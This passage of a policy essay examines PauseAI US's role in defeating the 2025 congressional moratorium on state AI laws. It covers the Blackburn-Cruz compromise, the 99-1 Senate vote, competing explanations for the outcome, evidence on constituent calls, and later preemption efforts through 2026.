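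Common Sense Media also commissioned a poll in which more than four in five voters agreed that America "shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". Few people would disagree with a statement worded that way. The poll suggests that the moratorium was easy to attack, but it is poor evidence of how much voters cared.

### In what sense they were allies

PauseAI US and these groups wanted the same provision removed, but there is no public sign that they worked together. PauseAI US did not sign the letters of 19 May, 25 June or 30 June, and Common Sense Media did not list it among the organizers or supporters of the petition. Demand Progress's partners in its campaign to track senators' votes were Encode and the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. The clearest link is that PauseAI US's later email templates cited the opposition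 of state attorneys general and legislators as a reason to oppose the ban.

By contrast, some of the other groups clearly coordinated. The petition and the state legislators' letter share whole phrases, including a passage about "new threats online" to young people and scams aimed at the elderly.

PauseAI US also did not sign two later letters from Demand Progress. The first went to President Trump on 23 July, when the White House was considering preemption as part of its AI Action Plan. More than 250 organizations signed the second, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), in November, on the same day that PauseAI US held its first calling session against preemption in the defense bill. Both the letter and the calls were aimed partly at the Armed Services Committees, the natural target for anyone trying to change a defense bill.

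PauseAI US's absence from the Demand Progress letters is not evidence of a quarrel, since other opponents also signed some letters and not others. ARI signed both spring letters but neither the July nor the November one, though it still opposed preemption. That November, *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*, by ARI's MacKenzie, publicized a new appeal from state legislators. The Future of Life Institute did not sign the May letter or the 25 June letter, but it signed the 30 June letter. PauseAI US had a staff of three and may never have been invited to sign. It might also have hesitated over the Demand Progress text, which recommends regulation partly because it speeds the adoption of AI, while PauseAI US wants frontier development stopped.

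### Which danger to put first

Late in both Demand Progress letters, after points about discrimination, children and deepfakes, the signers warned of "large-scale threats" such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the production of biological weapons. This warning took up only part of one sentence, and the signers did not mention loss of human control. The letter of 30 June mentioned none of these dangers. PauseAI US, by contrast, told its callers to talk about mass harm within a few years and gave them no everyday example.

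The coalition included nurses, musicians and school superintendents, and most of its members did not join to prevent human extinction, so it had to argue from concerns they shared. Deepfakes and abusive chatbots had already harmed people, and senators could defend specific state laws against some of these harms. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's statement after the vote, Carson attributed the moratorium's failure partly to its threat to "so many laws important to voters". Transformer's editor guessed that a moratorium that blocked only state rules on extreme risks, like those in Wiener's bill, would have passed. That fits Blackburn's willingness to compromise once she believed that children and artists were protected.

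The same compromise shows why it is risky for opponents to leave catastrophic risk to the end of their letters. If its exemptions had worked, they would have met the main objections of many child-safety groups and artists. But New York's RAISE Act, which covers frontier AI, would probably still have been unenforceable if the state had accepted the money. Thierer's plan of September 2025 also focused on preempting state rules for frontier AI. If opponents of preemption talk only about children and deepfakes, Congress can satisfy them with exemptions and still block the laws that matter most to PauseAI US.

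This was still a problem in May 2026, when Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was negotiating a preemption deal with the Republican Jay Obernolte. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) and its allies, including Encode and the Future of Life Institute, urged Trahan in a letter to withdraw from the talks. They cited a press report that a deal might block laws in California and New York, which had both passed frontier AI laws by then. But the laws they defended by name covered deepfake pornography and children's online safety. PauseAI US did not sign that letter either.

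A group that exists to warn of catastrophe also gains little by repeating what 140 better-known organizations are already saying about discrimination. Da Rui and Fournes, writing about the separate international PauseAI, recall a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them about the danger but felt unable to act without public support. Callers who talk only about deepfakes do not build public support for acting on that danger.

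The weakness of the PauseAI US approach was that its callers had no law to point to. That changed in September 2025, when California enacted SB 53, which protects employees of AI companies who report catastrophic risks even if no one has broken a law. In December, a group of whistleblower organizations, joined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, used SB 53 to argue against preemption. Their letter, Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), named loss of control, biological weapons and "power grabs", and explained which protection workers would lose. PauseAI US could not have made that argument in May, but it could have kept its warning about mass harm and added one sentence about a law already in force in the caller's own state.

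## The Senate vote and the dispute over what caused it

Once the parliamentarian had cleared the moratorium, its opponents needed 51 votes to strike it on the Senate floor. By 27 June, most of the 47 Democrats seemed ready to vote to do so, according to the Texas Tribune (2025). If all of them did, four Republicans would be enough. Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky had already publicly opposed the measure. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was its most outspoken Republican critic, but she was open to a deal. Axios (2025) reported that she had proposed a two-year pause with exemptions for civil torts and for laws on children's online safety.

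### The five-year deal

On 29 June Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a five-year version of the moratorium. She accepted it partly because she thought Cruz would then be more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to a Politico report that Transformer cites.

The Congressional Record (2025) prints the text as amendment 2602. The amendment still bound only states that took a share of the $500 million in new broadband money. The main change was that Cruz and Blackburn added examples to the exemption for "generally applicable" laws, including laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. But the exemption covered only laws that could address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

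At 9:55 that night Bullock and Arnold published an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). The burden condition comes at the end of the list of examples, just after "a body of common law". If it applied only to common law, the child-safety and voice laws would be safe. But Bullock and Arnold argued that the comma between the list and the condition suggests that the condition covers every item. Common law is also general by nature and unlikely to burden AI in particular, so a condition aimed at common law alone would have little purpose. They concluded, as Common Sense Media's coalition did the next day, that laws such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act would probably fail the condition. They added that the new condition might catch some laws that the earlier draft had spared, such as those on facial recognition and data protection.

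The R Street Institute took the opposite view in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. It argued that the new examples only spelled out what the moratorium had always exempted, and that the real danger was that states would stretch the exemption to regulate AI under another name. If the examples changed nothing, Blackburn had won little beyond a shorter pause.

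### Monday 30 June

On Monday morning the moratorium seemed to have enough votes to pass. Nguyen reconstructs the day in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, an article for The Verge based largely on interviews with participants. At about 8 a.m. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who heads the Article III Project, called Steve Bannon, the former Trump aide who hosts the *War Room* show. Davis asked to use the first hour of that day's show to attack the compromise, which he considered worse than the original. The two men and their guests spent hours urging viewers to contact their senators. Bannon also called Blackburn and told her that his audience would support her if she backed out.

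Other advocacy groups sent LawAI's analysis to Senate leaders, according to Transformer. The American Civil Liberties Union asked senators to support an amendment by Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey that would strike the moratorium, and warned that it would count the vote in its ratings of senators (Venzke (2025)).

Around 6 p.m. Bannon announced on air that Blackburn had changed her mind. She confirmed it two hours later, calling the provision "not acceptable". By 9 p.m. she had filed her own amendment to strike the moratorium, with Cantwell as cosponsor. Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and the Democrats made 50 votes, one short of the number needed, and Susan Collins of Maine, a Republican moderate, then signed on.

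President Trump might still have saved the measure by endorsing it publicly. Cruz told the Senate that Trump had called the compromise "terrific" the night before. According to the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025), Davis said he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral, despite pressure from Cruz, the White House AI adviser David Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Trump made no statement that night.

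After 4 a.m. on 1 July, Cruz withdrew the compromise. He said many colleagues would "prefer not to vote on this matter" and suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. The Senate adopted her amendment, number 2814, by 99 to 1 in roll call 363, with Cruz voting to strike his own provision. The Congressional Record lists the amendment as Blackburn's "for herself and Ms. Cantwell". EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) also names Collins as a sponsor, and Inside Privacy adds Markey.

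The only vote against came from Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the wider budget bill and had just announced his retirement. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) does not report him giving a reason. The House passed the Senate's version of the bill on 3 July, and Trump signed it the next day.

### A close fight with a lopsided count

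The 99 to 1 vote is a poor measure of how many senators opposed the moratorium. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation of technology, described it as an effort by Republican leaders to reunite their party before the final vote on the budget. He said the leaders had intended a vote of 100 to 0 and that the opponents' real margin was very small. Erwin, in *The Senate misses its moment on AI*, likewise calls the vote an agreement to drop the issue for the sake of the larger bill.

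Both men supported preemption and had a reason to play down the defeat. But the Senate record supports their main point, because Cruz gave up before the vote and tried to spare his colleagues from having to vote. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which was on the winning side, also recalled that everyone "sort of realised that the votes weren't there". Woolf, who quotes Beall in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, names Ron Johnson of Wisconsin as another Republican rebel. Johnson and the four senators in Nguyen's account would bring the votes against the moratorium to at least 52 if every Democrat held firm. A few more Republicans may have been ready to join them, but nobody has published a list.

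The fight was so close that anything that swayed one or two senators could have decided it. The competing claims of credit therefore depend mostly on why Blackburn withdrew, and to a lesser extent on why Collins joined her.

### Why Blackburn withdrew

PauseAI US attributed the vote to "public outcry", and several larger groups agreed. Accountable Tech said that dozens of organizations had mobilized "thousands of calls and messages" to senators. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America told The Markup that the result showed "everyday people" could defeat corporate overreach.

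The best argument for this view is that Cruz needed a compromise only because, in the weeks before the deal, governors, state legislators, parents and voters had made the original moratorium hard for some Republicans to support. It should have passed easily, since House and Senate leaders and the White House had all backed it. Blackburn told the Senate she regretted not finding terms that would protect the governors, state legislators, attorneys general and House members who had raised concerns. She did not mention calls from the public, though she may have had them in mind. Outcry explains the timing much less well, because Blackburn still agreed to a deal on Sunday after six weeks of it.

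Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor, gives more credit to organized groups. He thinks Blackburn might not have changed her mind without the coalition-building and campaigning of Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation, LawAI and others. This account fits the timing better, because LawAI's analysis appeared between the agreement and the reversal, and it matches the reason Blackburn gave on the floor, that there were "problems with the language". Other groups made the same objection on Monday, including Public Citizen, which called the exemptions "meaningless" because of the burden clause. But there is no public evidence that Blackburn or her staff read LawAI's analysis, and they could have reached the same conclusion from the text.

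Hashim doubts this was much of a victory for AI safety, since Blackburn turned against the deal only over laws protecting children and artists. He considers the result a win for Big Tech's opponents, whose interests happened to align with those of AI safety groups.

A third account gives most of the credit to the populist right. The Republican staffers and conservative lobbyists Nguyen spoke to thought the reversal was "entirely" due to Bannon and Davis. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute said events had "basically" gone the way the two men described. His agreement is fairly strong evidence, because an AI safety organization had good reason to claim the win for itself. Adam Thierer, who first proposed the moratorium, also told the Associated Press that Republican hostility to large technology companies was decisive.

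Much of the detail, however, comes from Bannon and Davis, and Blackburn's office disputed that Bannon had persuaded her. Bannon announced her decision before the public knew of it, but he could have known about it without having caused it. One lobbyist had already heard by 2 p.m. that she would probably offer an amendment to strike the moratorium.

The legal and populist accounts are compatible. LawAI's analysis gave Blackburn a reason she could state in public, and Bannon's audience gave her some protection from Republican voters if she abandoned a deal that Trump liked. Neither account explains Collins's decision, and nobody seems to have reported her reasons.

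Catastrophic risk hardly came up in these accounts. Blackburn spoke on the floor about children, entertainers and online privacy. Davis talked about copyright, harm to children and bias against conservatives. When Cruz listed those who had hated the deal, he named China, Democratic politicians, a teachers' union leader and "radical leftwing groups", but nobody who warns of human extinction. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene came closest to raising the issue when she warned that nobody knows what AI will be capable of in ten years. Some people may have worried about catastrophe in private, and LawAI and Encode do work on such risks. But if PauseAI US's callers influenced the result, it was probably by adding to the number of objections, since the senators who decided it gave reasons other than catastrophic risk.

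### What phone calls can do

The best evidence that constituent calls change votes comes from Michigan, where in 2011 the legislature was considering a bill to make public schools adopt anti-bullying policies. For *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2014) worked with a group campaigning for the bill and randomly assigned legislators to receive calls or not. A consulting firm telephoned voters, read them a short description of the bill, asked if they would tell their legislator to support it, and immediately connected those who agreed. The targets were 22, 33 or 65 calls per legislator, spread evenly over two weeks.

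Being assigned to receive calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. In a later summary, Bergan (2015) adds that the number of calls had no detectable effect. State legislators rarely hear from voters on most bills, so a few calls may be enough to get their attention.

That finding does not transfer well to the Senate in June 2025, though it seems encouraging for a campaign with only 500 calls. The Michigan experiment compared legislators who got some calls with legislators who got none from the campaign, and the bill drew little other campaigning. Every senator had presumably already heard about the moratorium from other groups. Bergan also expected smaller effects on issues that are better known or more partisan. The moratorium did not divide the parties neatly, which makes an effect from the calls more plausible, but it was part of the most prominent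 bill of the year.

*Writing Your Representatives*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that reviews this research, reports that a typical member of Congress received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013. At the lower rate, a senator would receive about 6,700 contacts in the 47 days between PauseAI US's first appeal and the vote. PauseAI US reported 500 calls, or about five per senator.

The calls may not have been spread evenly. If PauseAI US's callers had been distributed like the US population and had called only their own senators, Blackburn would have received about five calls and Collins one. If the group had directed all 500 calls at ten undecided Republicans, each would have received 50, within the Michigan range. But most of those callers would have been from other states, whereas every Michigan caller was a constituent. The first appeal also sent people to party leaders and the Budget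 Committee, so some of the 500 calls surely went to senators whose votes were never in doubt.

*Writing Your Representatives* builds a rough model from the Michigan study and an earlier experiment with emails in New Hampshire. It scales the results up to Congress by population and assumes that members of Congress are twice as hard to influence as state legislators. In this model, a campaign of 19,000 messages has a 1 percent chance of changing the outcome of a vote. By the same reasoning, 500 calls would have about one chance in 4,000. A close vote improves those odds, but even if each call were ten times as effective as the model assumes, the chance would be about one in 400. *Writing Your Representatives* calls the evidence behind the model weak, and two experiments on state bills are a thin basis for any estimate about the Senate.

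Davis said that 3,000 of Bannon's viewers made 9,000 contacts with their home-state senators, mostly on the day Blackburn was deciding. That is 18 times the PauseAI US total, and the contacts were better timed and came from the Republican base. Under the model, they would still have had less than a 1 percent chance of changing the outcome. Either the contacts mattered much less than Davis believes, or the model is unreliable for a day when one senator's decision could settle the matter. The second seems quite possible, since the model averages over many votes that no campaign could have changed.

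On 19 May, the forecasters quoted under Elmore and De Simone's appeal gave a ten-year ban a 28 percent chance of passing, so it was already more likely to fail when PauseAI US began its campaign. They presumably expected some opposition, so their estimate does not show what would have happened without it. They also made the estimate before the House passed the bill and the parliamentarian cleared Cruz's version. By the morning of 30 June, the chance of some moratorium passing must have been considerably higher, although the proposed ban would by then have lasted five years.

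### Later attempts at preemption

Brett Guthrie, who had introduced the moratorium in the House, promised within days to keep working on it. In November 2025 House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said that Republicans were looking at putting preemption into the NDAA, the annual defense bill (quoted in Tech Oversight Project, 2025). Trump endorsed the effort. It again drew opposition from both parties, and PauseAI US held calling sessions against it in November. Scalise conceded in early December that the defense bill wasn't the "best place" for preemption. Transformer concluded that preemption without a meaningful federal standard was now "dead in the water".

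The White House then tried to act without Congress. Trump had already threatened to sue states over their AI laws and cut their federal funding, according to UnHerd (2025). On 11 December he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to withhold some remaining BEAD money from states whose laws it considered onerous. Cruz had also tied broadband funds to state AI laws in June. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so states can keep enforcing theirs unless a court stops them, though some may hesitate if they could lose funding.

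In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Unlike the moratorium, it would impose a requirement in return: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have to undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

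House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states then wrote to Congress to oppose its preemption clause. They argued that it would override state laws without a federal framework to replace them (MacKenzie, *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*). The objection is fair for laws on discrimination or privacy, which audits of a few large developers might not replace. It is less fair to the draft's provisions on frontier AI, although one safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

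The draft was narrower than the moratorium in most respects, but it would probably still cover state laws on frontier AI, such as New York's RAISE Act.

As of early December 2026, Congress still has not preempted state AI laws. EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every federal attempt to override them since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard, which would reopen the question of how much state law to override.
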